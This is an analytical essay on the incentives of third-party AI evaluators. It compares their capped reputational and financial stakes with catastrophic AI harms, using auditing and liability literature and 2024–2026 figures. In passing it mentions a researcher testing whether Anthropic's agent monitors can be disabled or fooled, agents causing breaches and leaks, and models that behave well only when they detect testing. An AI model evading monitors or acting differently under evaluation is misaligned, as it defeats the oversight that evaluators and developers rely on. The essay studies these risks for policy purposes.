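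Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found that insolvency and escape can partly offset each other. Here they multiply instead, because the harm has a fixed size and care affects only its probability.

Delay weakens the threat further. If a catastrophe comes ten years after the evaluation, a $50 million loss then is worth about $19 million today at a 10% discount rate. The people who chose the cheaper tests may also have left the firm by then.

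The chance of being held to account, q, could rise or fall with the size of the harm. A major disaster will attract official inquiries that a minor one would not, which should raise q. But Weil points out that some catastrophes could leave the legal system unable to function, so no court could assign blame. A disaster could also end the whole AI industry, and an evaluator would then lose its business even if nobody blamed it, which amounts to setting q at 1 for the reputational part of the stake. In all these cases, the evaluator still can't lose more than B, however large H is.

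### How competition changes the calculation

More competition among evaluators would probably make laxity more tempting. A developer with more evaluators to choose from can more easily reward a lenient one, which raises g. Competition also lowers fees, which reduces the future profits that make a reputation worth protecting. In McLennan and Park's model, reputable auditors charge more than disreputable ones and refuse bribes to keep that premium. If too many auditors have good reputations, the premium shrinks until reputable auditors start taking bribes too. McLennan and Park conclude that reputation works only where something keeps new firms out of the reputable part of the market.

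Keeping new firms out can also encourage laxity. *Intermediaries Revisited* argues that mature certification markets settle on a handful of firms, because clients find it expensive to switch and outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the work. Those barriers give established certifiers profits worth protecting, but they also let certifiers save money by occasionally cutting back on accuracy. Laxity can therefore be profitable even where no catastrophe is possible and the cap on losses is irrelevant. A protected evaluator has more to lose but a smaller chance of losing it, so it is unclear whether q × B would be higher or lower than in a competitive market. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the difference hardly matters, because an evaluator is unlikely to have $20 billion to lose in either kind of market.

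### Where the argument comes from

No single work seems to set out this argument in full. Its parts come from separate literatures that few writers have combined. Shavell and his successors studied injurers' assets but not their reputations. Klein and Leffler, like DeAngelo, treated reputation as a bond, but none of them asked what happens when the harm to outsiders is thousands of times larger than the bond.

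Mann (1999) comes close to the point about the cap in *Verification Institutions in Financing Transactions*, observing that the value of a reputation is generally limited by the size of the business it belongs to, which limits the size of the transactions it can support. A small firm that owns little besides its reputation would be ruined by losing it, but that reputation still can't credibly back a very large promise. Mann was writing about borrowers who want lenders to trust them, where reputation often works well because a borrower can easily lose more in future business than the amount of one loan. The article also treats third parties who vouch for borrowers as posting a similar reputational bond, but it does not extend the size limit to a verifier whose mistake could cause a catastrophe.

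Writers on auditing treated catastrophic losses mostly as a problem of liability and insurance. In *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk*, Cunningham (2007) considered claims so large that an audit firm could not pay them and stay in business. The debate at the time was about whether the law should cap auditors' damages. Cunningham proposed instead that audit firms sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers would bear part of the loss. In *Beyond Liability*, Cunningham noted that earlier work on gatekeepers had concentrated on designing the right liability rules while relying on reputation to enforce itself. People who studied the limits of liability could therefore assume that reputation would fill the gap, which may be why the cap on reputational losses got so little attention.

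Weil appears to have made the first explicit comparison between a judgment-proof party and a paid AI auditor, in July 2026. Weil remarks in passing that insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor in an extreme catastrophe, because the losses would exceed what the insurers could pay. Weil objects to auditors mainly because of who hires them. Fear for their reputations and licences gives auditors some reason to be rigorous, but Weil expects pressure from developers, who favour lenient auditors, to overwhelm it.

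That objection is about g. A government could meet it by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, but their stake would still be capped. In the example with the $50 million stake, an evaluator with no client to please would have to spend $1 million on careful work to save itself $5,000.

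## How evaluators' stakes compare with the harms at issue

The $50 million stake in the earlier examples was invented, but it is realistic for a specialised evaluator, which could lose anywhere from a few million dollars to a few hundred million. The harms that lawmakers and researchers worry about range from around $1 billion to trillions of dollars.

### Nonprofit evaluators

METR's finances are partly public because it is a US charity. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives figures from METR's 2024 tax filing, the latest listed. METR took in $13.6 million that year, spent $8.2 million, and ended the year with $5.4 million after subtracting its debts. Donations made up 99.7% of its income, and it earned nothing from selling services.

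If METR had lost a lawsuit at the end of 2024, the victims could have collected roughly $5.4 million. Its other stakes are future donations, access to models and perhaps its employees' careers.

The donations are the easiest of these to value. If they continued forever at the 2024 level, they would be worth $136 million today at a 10% discount rate. Adding the $5.4 million gives a stake of about $141 million. This is a generous ceiling, because most of the money pays for salaries and computing that METR would no longer need if it closed. METR has grown since 2024, but donors would have to give it about $100 million a year for this ceiling to reach $1 billion.

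Other nonprofits in the field operate on a similar scale. Epoch AI, which tests models on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, lists about $26 million in 2026 grants from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in *Funders*. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the same foundation.

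The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is smaller. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). AVERI does not carry out audits itself. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a think tank that wants outside auditing of frontier AI to become effective and universal. If an audit missed a danger, the mistake would therefore be the auditor's, though a scandal could still discredit the kind of auditing that AVERI promotes.

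Stan also reported that the next wave of grants for AI safety depended on AI companies' stock market listings. If so, those grants rise and fall with AI share prices, and a catastrophe that ruined the AI industry would eliminate many of them, regardless of who was to blame.

METR has tried to keep its funding separate from the companies it assesses. Its founder, Barnes, was once open to donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AVERI accepts donations from such employees if they are not executives.

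### Access and careers

An evaluator's access to models is valuable but has no market price. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information about how the companies used those models. One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Few outsiders can do such work, even if they are willing to pay. METR says on its website that AI companies have also supplied it with access and tokens (the units in which they sell model use) for both its research and its evaluations.

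Access is a seriously flawed part of a reputational bond, though, because fear of losing it could make an evaluator more lenient. An evaluator might lose access for missing a danger, since developers gain little from a discredited evaluator's approval. But a developer might also withdraw access because an evaluator is too strict, and could do so the day after a strict evaluation, whereas a missed danger may not come to light for years.

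The threat of career damage is also a weak deterrent, because an engineer whose evaluator closed could easily end up with a pay rise, unless their own name became attached to the failure. METR's highest-paid listed employee earned about $244,000 in 2024, and Barnes said that fundraising limited recruitment, especially because AI companies were offering so much more. Kahn notes that the companies auditors would examine often hire away people with the right skills. Even if fifty people each lost $100,000 a year for five years, they would lose only $25 million in total.

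### Commercial evaluators and accounting firms

Investors sometimes put a price on an entire commercial evaluator. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models for developers, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, according to the technology news site TechCrunch. That valuation is probably well above Irregular's stake as an evaluator, because it includes the firm's cash and the profits that investors hope for from other security products, some of which would survive a scandal over one evaluation. The firm could be worth much more or less today, but $450 million is a reasonable upper limit on what its owners could have lost at the time.

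The big accounting firms are far larger. Deloitte, the largest accounting network, reported revenue of $70.5 billion for the year to May 2025. The firms belong to their partners and have no stock market value. Much of the partners' income is pay for work they could do elsewhere. If the part of their income that depends on the firm's reputation were 5% of revenue, or about $3.5 billion a year, the franchise value would be about $35 billion at a 10% discount rate. The 5% is a guess, and 2% or 10% would be just as defensible.

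In the earlier example, careful work cost $2 million and lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If a failed AI evaluation would destroy the entire accounting business, an evaluator with $35 billion at stake would be careful, because careful work would save it an expected $3.5 million. If the failure would drive away only a tenth of that business, the stake would be $3.5 billion and careful work would save an expected $350,000, less than it costs. The member firms are also legally separate in each country, so victims who sued one of them usually couldn't collect from the rest.

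### Government institutes

A government institute has a budget and a mandate, but it isn't a business whose owners could lose their investment. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. After a bad failure, ministers could cut the institute's budget or give its work to another body, and its leaders might lose their jobs. The state behind the institute can tax and borrow, so it could compensate victims on a scale that no evaluator could match, but the officials who decide how thoroughly to test a model would not pay that compensation themselves.

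### Harms from $1 billion to $16 trillion

California and New York both use $1 billion in damage as a threshold in their frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law. These thresholds determine which risks developers must plan for and report, but they don't require anyone to pay $1 billion.

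The largest corporate payments for harm far exceed that threshold. BP put the cost of its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico at around $65 billion, including the cleanup and fines. In 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They could afford it partly because they kept selling cigarettes and raised the price, but an evaluator that had lost its clients would have no such income.

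In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) suggests two disasters as reference points for the harm AI might cause. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage in 2005, and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could cause more. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and AI could help someone release a worse virus. Weil uses the same $16 trillion figure and concludes that no private pool of capital could cover a loss of that size.

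The $16 trillion comes from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, who published it in a medical journal in October 2020. Nearly half of it, $7.6 trillion, was lost economic output. The rest was mostly a value placed on deaths and illness. Cutler and Summers expected 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million, which comes to about $4.4 trillion. More than a million Americans eventually died, but the economy recovered faster than forecasters had expected, so the estimate was too low for deaths and too high for lost output. The figure is good enough to show the scale of such a disaster, but it covers only the United States.

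At $7 million per life, 50 deaths amount to $350 million, so an incident could count as a catastrophe under California's law while causing well under $1 billion of harm. Money stops being a useful measure for the largest harms, because nobody could pay damages for an extinction-level event. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes such an event.

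### What developers could lose

AI developers have far more at stake than their evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026. That is about 12,000 times the generous ceiling for METR in 2024. Earlier that month, Deutscher (2026) put OpenAI's value at $1.25 trillion in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

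These valuations change quickly. Anthropic's initial share price implied a value of $1.5 trillion, which rose to $2.01 trillion when trading opened and then fell. The valuations are also upper limits on what the owners could lose, since some of the business might survive a catastrophe.

Victims could collect much less than these sums. A company's market value depends mostly on expected future profits, and a catastrophe would lower those expectations just as the claims arrived. Anthropic's share sale, the largest ever, raised $81 billion, less than the damage from Katrina. OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers, according to a report that Deutscher cites, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

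Even the full market values fall well short of the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to the United States, as does the value of every other company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. Apple, the most valuable, was worth $5.1 trillion in November 2026, less than a third of that estimate and less than the lost output alone.

A developer can therefore be too careless about the worst disasters for the same reason as an evaluator. Suppose delaying a new model by a month would lower the probability of a $16 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. That reduction in risk would be worth $1.6 billion to society but at most $125 million to OpenAI's owners. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. If the delay cost it 5% of a month's revenue, it would lose about $208 million, more than the reduction in risk would be worth to its owners.

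For smaller disasters, the developer's large stake partly addresses the worry that developers will look for lenient evaluators. A company that could lose a trillion dollars has good reason to find out whether its model is dangerous. But it may want rigorous tests for its own use and a mild report for everyone else, particularly if a harsh report would delay a release.

### Stakes and harms side by side

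The table divides each harm by each stake. A result above 1 means that the harm exceeds everything the organisation could lose.

| Organisation | Rough stake | Date and reliability of the stake | $1 billion harm (threshold in state laws) | $125 billion harm (estimate for Katrina, 2005) | $16 trillion harm (2020 estimate for COVID-19, US only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, net assets only | $5.4 million | End of 2024, from a tax filing | 185 | 23,000 | 3 million |
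| METR, with all future donations | $141 million | 2024 donations continued forever; a ceiling, but METR has grown since | 7 | 890 | 110,000 |
| Irregular | $450 million | September 2025, press report of a private valuation; probably too high as a stake | 2 | 280 | 36,000 |
| Deloitte's network | $35 billion | Revenue for the year to May 2025; the profit share is a guess | 0.03 | 4 | 460 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | November 2026, press report of a private valuation; an upper limit | Under 0.001 | 0.1 | 13 |
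| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | November 19, 2026, market value; an upper limit | Under 0.001 | 0.07 | 9 |

On these figures, specialised evaluators become judgment-proof before the harm reaches the $1 billion in the state laws. At the end of 2024, METR could not have paid for a $10 million harm. A big accounting network could absorb a $1 billion loss but probably not one the size of Katrina, and a single national firm could absorb less. The largest developers are worth several times the damage from Katrina, but they might struggle to raise the cash after a disaster, and none of them could pay for the damage from another COVID-19.

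Most of the stakes are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but that hardly affects the comparison for the largest harms. If METR's ceiling were ten times higher, a $16 trillion harm would still be 11,000 times as large. The uncertainty matters more for harms near $1 billion, because a commercial evaluator that had doubled or tripled in value since 2025 could have about that much to lose.

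## When a small stake still produces careful evaluation

Many people with little to lose do careful work, and an evaluator with a small stake may too, for reasons the calculation has so far left out. Most of these reasons make rigour several times more valuable to the evaluator, which still isn't enough to motivate it when a catastrophe is very rare, but a few could overturn the result.

### If the public forgives careful evaluators

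People may ask how an evaluator did its work before they decide whether to trust it again. If they forgive an evaluator that was careful but unlucky, reputation works like a negligence rule, and a smaller stake can be enough to produce careful evaluation.

Suppose an AI product has a 5% chance of causing a disaster after a lax evaluation and a 4% chance after a careful one. Laxity gains the evaluator $2 million in saved costs and extra business. If any disaster ruins the evaluator, careful work lowers its risk of ruin by 1 percentage point, so it needs a stake of $200 million before careful work pays. If the public forgives careful evaluators, careful work removes the entire 5% risk, and a stake of $40 million is enough. The evaluator's condition becomes

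c + g ≤ p × q × B

where p is the probability of a disaster after a lax evaluation. Forgiveness helps most when even careful tests miss most of the danger, because p is then many times larger than Δ.

The stake still limits how much care the public can demand. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. They very roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest level takes weeks or a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months and costs $1 million or more, and the top two could cost several million dollars a year. With a 5% risk of disaster, an evaluator with $50 million at stake would spend at most $2.5 million to protect its reputation. It might do second-level work if the public expected it, but it would probably ignore a demand for anything higher.

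All this depends on people being able to tell careful work from lax work after a disaster, and experiments on how people judge auditors are discouraging. In *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, Kadous (2000) had volunteers act as jurors and judge auditors after an audit failure. When the consequences were moderate, the volunteers judged auditors who had done better work less harshly. When the consequences were severe, they judged good and bad auditors equally harshly. *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases* (Kadous, 2001) proposed that jurors treat their own bad feelings about the outcome as evidence that the auditor is to blame. If the public reacted to an AI catastrophe this way, the evaluator in the example would again need $200 million at stake.

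Partial forgiveness gives results in between. If the public ruins half of the careful evaluators that have bad luck and all of the lax ones, the required stake is about $67 million. If it can't tell them apart and ruins half of each group, the required stake is $400 million, because lax evaluators have a 50% chance of escaping ruin.

Mock jurors may be a poor guide, since an evaluator's future depends mostly on developers, donors and officials, who know more about testing. But expertise alone isn't enough to judge an audit. *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability* (Pritchard, 2005) describes an audit as largely a black box to outsiders. Judging one afterwards takes both specialised knowledge and access to the audit firm's records, and false accounts may only mean that determined insiders deceived a competent auditor. An AI evaluator can offer the same excuse. At the lowest of the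 four levels, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors take the company's word for most things and can't detect deliberate concealment.

Better records would help a small stake produce careful evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want each evaluation to state which version of a system the evaluator tested, for which uses, and what it left out. People could then check whether the evaluator had done what it promised. But an evaluator could protect its reputation by promising very little.

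Lawsuits and official inquiries can also show whether an evaluator was unlucky or careless. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, argues that markets punish some misconduct too much and some too little, partly because companies create confusion and find scapegoats. Investigators then uncover internal e-mails that show what managers knew and whether a failure was an isolated mistake or typical of the company. An e-mail telling staff to skip the slow tests would convince most people that the evaluator was careless. So a court can help discipline even an evaluator with almost no money to pay damages.

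Even with perfect records, requiring proof of causation can cancel the advantage of a negligence rule. In the example, careful work would have prevented only one disaster in five. If a lax evaluator loses its reputation only in those cases, the required stake returns to $200 million. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, proved a version of this for courts that catch negligent people only some of the time. With a $50 million stake and a $2 million gain from laxity, the formulas imply that the evaluator is careful if the chance of being held to account is at least 80%. If people also insist on proof that carelessness made the difference, no chance is high enough, because even a lax evaluator certain to be caught would lose only $500,000 on average.

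Shavell proposes an easier test, under which a speeding driver pays if the accident would not have happened had the driver stayed off the road. Under the equivalent test, an evaluator pays if the disaster would not have happened without its approval. This works well when a developer needs approval to release a model. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the evaluator can escape liability under this test too.

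### Is any single client worth a reputation?

Many lawyers and accountants doubt that a gatekeeper would ever risk its reputation for one client. The classic statement of this view is in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, a 1990 American court case. Continental Illinois, a large bank, had come so close to collapse in the 1980s that taxpayers put in about $2 billion, and investors accused its auditor of joining in a fraud. Judge Easterbrook (1990) found the accusation implausible. In a passage that Pritchard quotes, he called a reputation for honesty an accountant's greatest asset. He reasoned that the auditor would lose far more if people thought it would hide a client's fraud than it earned from two years of the bank's fees, so taking part would have been irrational.

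Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of Ernst & Young, made the same argument in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* He said partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation mattered too much.

This reasoning compares the fee with the whole reputation but leaves out the probability of losing it. The omission hardly matters for fraud at a failing bank, because the failure brings in investigators, but it changes the conclusion for a rare catastrophe.

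The argument also depends on the evaluator having many clients. Suppose all of an evaluator's clients are equally profitable and each would leave for good after a strict report. With three clients, strictness towards one costs a third of the evaluator's franchise value, while leniency puts all of it at risk. Leniency therefore pays unless it adds at least a 1 in 3 chance of ruin. With 500 clients, the threshold is 1 in 500. For a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin to deter leniency, the evaluator would need 10,000 clients. The size of the franchise cancels out, so an evaluator doesn't become more independent by charging the same three clients more.

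Kalkar and colleagues point out that AI evaluators have few clients, and that those clients control the terms of the work whether they invite an evaluator or pay one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe the models also risk losing access or facing legal threats. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that dependence on developers' money makes evaluations less informative. One of its examples is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, where Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model before releasing Llama 4.

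The developer also depends on the evaluator. Few organisations can carry out a deep review of an AI company, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so a developer that has publicly promised outside scrutiny can't easily replace an evaluator it dislikes. Ending the relationship would also attract attention. This probably gives the best-known evaluators more protection than newcomers, and that protection will weaken as more firms enter the field.

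A reputation is also worth little to a firm that will soon close or be sold. Langenbucher lists such end-game situations among the reasons a gatekeeper may accommodate its clients. If an evaluator earning $5 million a year expects to close or sell up in three years, its remaining profits are worth about $12 million at a 10% discount rate, compared with $50 million if they continued forever. A three-year horizon is not unreasonable in a field that changes this fast.

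Easterbrook conceded that individual auditors' interests might differ from their firm's, but thought that covering up a fraud would end even the most promising career. He also pointed out that the firm's partners shared none of the gain from any fraud and would bear much of the loss. Pritchard replied that an employee's career may depend more on keeping one client than on the firm's reputation. Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, apparently accounted for all the filings of the partner who led its audit.

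Someone who spends months inside an AI company is in a similar position to that partner. The company's staff become colleagues, and the company may be a future employer that pays far more. American law bars senior audit staff from taking senior financial jobs at a client within a year, and Brundage and colleagues recommend similar waiting periods for AI auditors at the second level of assurance and above. A waiting period makes a job offer less tempting. Pritchard worries most that auditors who work closely with a client's managers come to see things their way without noticing, and a waiting period does less to prevent that.

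### Small failures as a warning

An evaluator that cuts corners on tests for rare catastrophes may become careless in its other work too. It will then miss ordinary security flaws, pass models whose safeguards fail in the first week, and publish results that others can't reproduce. If clients and donors notice, it will lose business and funding long before any disaster.

The business an evaluator loses after small failures could easily be enough to keep it careful. Suppose laxity raises the chance of an embarrassing failure from 5% to 30% per evaluation, and each failure costs the evaluator $10 million in lost business. Laxity then adds $2.5 million in expected cost, more than the $2 million the evaluator gains from it, so careful work pays even if a catastrophe never happens. This holds even if the evaluator's total stake stays at $50 million, because small failures happen often.

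AI produces plenty of incidents to learn from. Kalkar and colleagues mention several from 2026 in which AI agents hacked into government data or leaked users' information. Each one gives people a reason to ask who tested the system and what they reported.

Some evidence suggests that clients respond to modest signals of quality. Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's work. Pritchard cites research by Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox, who found that firms gained a net 3.5% more clients after clean reviews and lost 6.8% after adverse ones. If an AI evaluator's clients reacted the same way, the difference between a good and a bad review would be worth about $5 million to an evaluator with $50 million at stake. If a bad review were likely to follow, that would deter laxity on one evaluation, but not on four a year that together gained the evaluator $8 million. Reviews can also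 miss the problem entirely, as when Deloitte & Touche passed Arthur Andersen's systems shortly before Andersen collapsed.

An evaluator that catches common failures can still miss rare ones, as Hunt (2009) shows in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*. Rating agencies had long experience of judging ordinary bonds, but in the 2000s they gave high ratings to new securities built from risky mortgages, and many of these turned out far worse than their ratings implied. Hunt argues that an agency has no reputation to lose on a product it has never rated. Poor ratings of a new product might damage its reputation for rating older ones, but if the new market is big enough, the agency gains more there than it loses elsewhere. Investors may still be right to rely on the new ratings, as long as their quality is high enough on average.

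Evaluators often face new products in this sense, because each generation of models can bring dangers that nobody has tested for. A good record on last year's dangers shows diligence, which probably carries over to new ones, but skill carries over less reliably. A team that is excellent at finding software flaws may have no idea how to recognise a model that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

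The lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe can detect dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, but not those that take sophisticated effort to bring out. Even their second level can miss long-running concealment. These limits also suggest that an evaluator could build a spotless record on the failures that standard tests reveal without anyone learning whether it was any good at finding the others.

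An evaluator can also choose where to be careful. If clients notice missed security flaws but can't check tests for biological weapons, a firm that wants to save money will cut back on the weapons tests. Small failures are most informative when the same work protects against both small and large harms. Trying to get around a model's safeguards is a good example of such work, because a weakness that lets a teenager make a scam website may also let someone else get help with a pathogen. Such weaknesses reveal much less about whether a model might one day deceive its developer.

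### People who care about more than the firm

The calculation treats an evaluator as a business that maximises profit, which is an odd description of a charity like METR. Its staff can't keep the money saved by skipping a test, and many of them could earn more at an AI company. They may care about their professional standing, their own survival, or preventing a catastrophe for its own sake.

The survival motive is weak. Suppose an evaluator has 50 staff, each of whom values their own life at $10 million, and a catastrophe would certainly kill them all. That adds $500 million to the evaluator's $50 million stake. Careful work that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is then worth $55,000 to them, eleven times as much as without the survival motive but still a small fraction of the $2 million they would give up. This example exaggerates the motive, because most catastrophes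 wouldn't kill everyone. A pandemic with a 1% death rate would add only $5 million to the stake.

The result changes only if the staff care about more people. For careful work to be worth $2 million to them, they would need about $20 billion at stake, or roughly 2,000 lives at $10 million each. Each of the 50 would have to value the lives of about 39 other people as much as their own. A person with a large family and many friends might value some of that number this much.

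Concern for strangers changes the calculation more deeply. Let w be the weight that the staff give to a dollar of harm to the rest of the world, compared with a dollar lost by their own organisation. Careful work is then worthwhile for them if

c + g ≤ Δ × (q × B + w × H)

The harm, H, now appears in the evaluator's condition for taking care. H is not multiplied by the chance of being held to account, because people who care about the victims do so whether or not anyone blames them. An evaluator who gives the victims' harm a weight of 2% will be careful when the possible catastrophe is $1 trillion, and a weight of 0.2% is enough when it is $10 trillion. Greater danger does lead these evaluators to take more care, so the argument's central claim is false for them.

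That objection is serious and may well describe some of the people who test AI models today, but it is less clear how far we can rely on it. Concern doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the harm. Someone may feel little more horror at ten million deaths than at one million. If concern stops growing at some point, the moral stake is capped, just as the financial one is. A reduction in risk of 1 in 10,000 may also be too small for anyone to feel, particularly at the end of a ten-day evaluation with a deadline.

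Dedicated people can also have reasons to be lenient. An evaluator that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs access to the most dangerous models, and a harsh report might end that access. Its staff may sincerely conclude that they can do more good by softening one report and keeping their access. They gain no money from this, but g is still positive because they value what the developer can give or withhold. Their concern about the catastrophe then gives them a reason to soften the report as well as a reason to be candid. They could be right to soften it in a particular case, but readers of the report would have no way of knowing.

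Professional standing is a useful stake because an evaluator can lose it for poor work before any disaster happens. The field is small, and many people in it could recognise poor work if they saw the details, but often they can't see them. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators publish their contract terms, payment arrangements and confidentiality agreements, partly because a restrictive agreement can keep critical findings secret. Without some such disclosure, colleagues have only the published report to judge by.

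Competition may drive scrupulous evaluators out of the market even if none of them lowers its standards. If nine out of ten evaluators are scrupulous and developers can choose freely, a developer that wants a lenient report only has to find the tenth. The other nine lose business. Donors can keep them operating, but the lenient evaluator may still end up evaluating a disproportionate share of the models that most need scrutiny.

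Growth raises a separate problem, because the field will soon need people who did not join it out of concern about catastrophe. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, and California has created a system for recognising verification organisations, though developers do not have to use them. Kalkar and colleagues also report that Anthropic has worked with the consulting company Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Commercial firms can be careful and their staff can have high professional standards, but the firms will have to keep clients and meet budgets, so the profit model will probably describe the field better in 2030 than it does now.

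### When rigour is cheap or leniency gains nothing

An evaluator with a tiny stake will still be careful if care costs it almost nothing. If it has $50 million at stake and care reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000, care is worthwhile only if its cost plus the gain from leniency is at most $5,000. Estimates from Brundage and colleagues suggest the real figure is far higher. Moving from their first level of assurance to the second costs at least $400,000 to $700,000. Even if leniency brought no extra business, the evaluator would pay for this step only if it lowered the probability of a disaster by about 1 percentage point.

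Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce these costs somewhat, but they think auditors may also need to spend more on computing power as the dangers grow, which could cancel out the savings. Working inside a company adds expenses such as background checks, supervised workspaces and special devices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could save money by sending fewer people or staying for less time, though the review would be less thorough.

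The cost that matters to the evaluator, however, is its own. If a client pays for every extra hour at a profitable rate, a longer evaluation earns the evaluator more, and c is negative. This happened to American auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required them to examine their clients' internal controls. Every client had to buy the extra work, and it was profitable. Pritchard cites a study of 97 companies whose average audit fee rose from $3.5 million to $5.8 million, largely because of the new requirement. The chairman of the industry's regulator complained that some auditors were doing too much, apparently because they feared lawsuits.

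Paying by the hour rewards long evaluations, though, and a long evaluation can still reach a lenient conclusion. The evaluator must also have nothing to gain from leniency. That could be the case if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, or if the developer wanted to know what was wrong with its model. Leniency might even hurt an evaluator, because alarming discoveries bring publicity and donors who worry about AI may give more to an organisation that finds dangers. This would favour thorough work, because thorough testers find more, but it would also favour exaggeration.

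### Which conditions defeat the argument

The table again uses the trillion-dollar example, in which an evaluator with $50 million at stake gains $2 million from laxity and careful work lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. A condition defeats the argument if it can make careful work more profitable than laxity for this evaluator, and only weakens the argument if it makes careful work more attractive but laxity still pays more.

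| Condition | Effect on the argument | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff care about harm to strangers, and care more when the harm is greater | Defeats it | They must count a dollar of that harm as at least 2 cents of their own |
| Someone else pays for rigour, and leniency brings no benefit | Defeats it | Cost and gain together must be $5,000 or less |
| Small failures reveal laxity in the tests that matter for catastrophes | Defeats it | Laxity must add, for instance, a 20% chance of losing $10 million |
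| The disaster is not rare | Defeats it | Careful work must lower its probability by 4 percentage points; if the public forgives careful evaluators, a 4% chance of disaster after lax work is enough |
| The public forgives careful evaluators, but the disaster is rare | Softens it | Careful work is worth $25,000 if lax work leaves a 0.05% chance of disaster |
| Staff fear for their own lives | Softens it | Careful work is worth $55,000 |
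| The public forgives careful evaluators and staff fear for their lives | Softens it | Careful work is worth $75,000 |
| The evaluator has so many clients that losing one hardly matters | Softens it | Laxity still saves $1 million in costs |

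## Evidence from firms and auditors facing claims beyond their means

Firms with few assets cause more than their share of harm in some industries, but they may also be younger, less skilled or worse equipped, so this doesn't show that a lack of assets makes them careless. The most useful studies examine legal changes that altered how much some firms could lose but didn't affect similar firms. There are good ones on industrial pollution and oil drilling, and a less conclusive one on financial auditors. For the largest harms, the evidence consists mostly of individual disasters.

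### Polluters whose parent companies no longer had to pay

An American law known as Superfund makes the owners and operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up. The average cleanup costs $43 million, which could easily bankrupt a small company. Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries of larger companies, so the government has an obvious reason to pursue the parent when a subsidiary can't pay. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when it could. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it had the power to, while others required much more. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that normal supervision of a subsidiary doesn't make a parent liable as an operator. The government has to show that the parent ran the polluting plant itself.

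The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some regions and changed little in the rest, where courts already applied a narrow rule. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference to measure how protection affects pollution. They followed the plants of 6,953 parents from 1994 to 2003, with about half of the plants in each kind of region. Their comparison controls for anything that affected all of a parent's plants, or all emissions of a particular chemical, in a given year.

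In the five years after the ruling, the plants with newly protected parents put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. The increase was about 17% for plants whose parents were publicly traded. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes probably didn't cause it.

Akey and Appel also looked at why the plants polluted more. Changes to the production process that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%. Output and employment did not noticeably change, so the extra pollution came from fewer precautions rather than from more production. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Pollution from chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as pollution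 from other chemicals.

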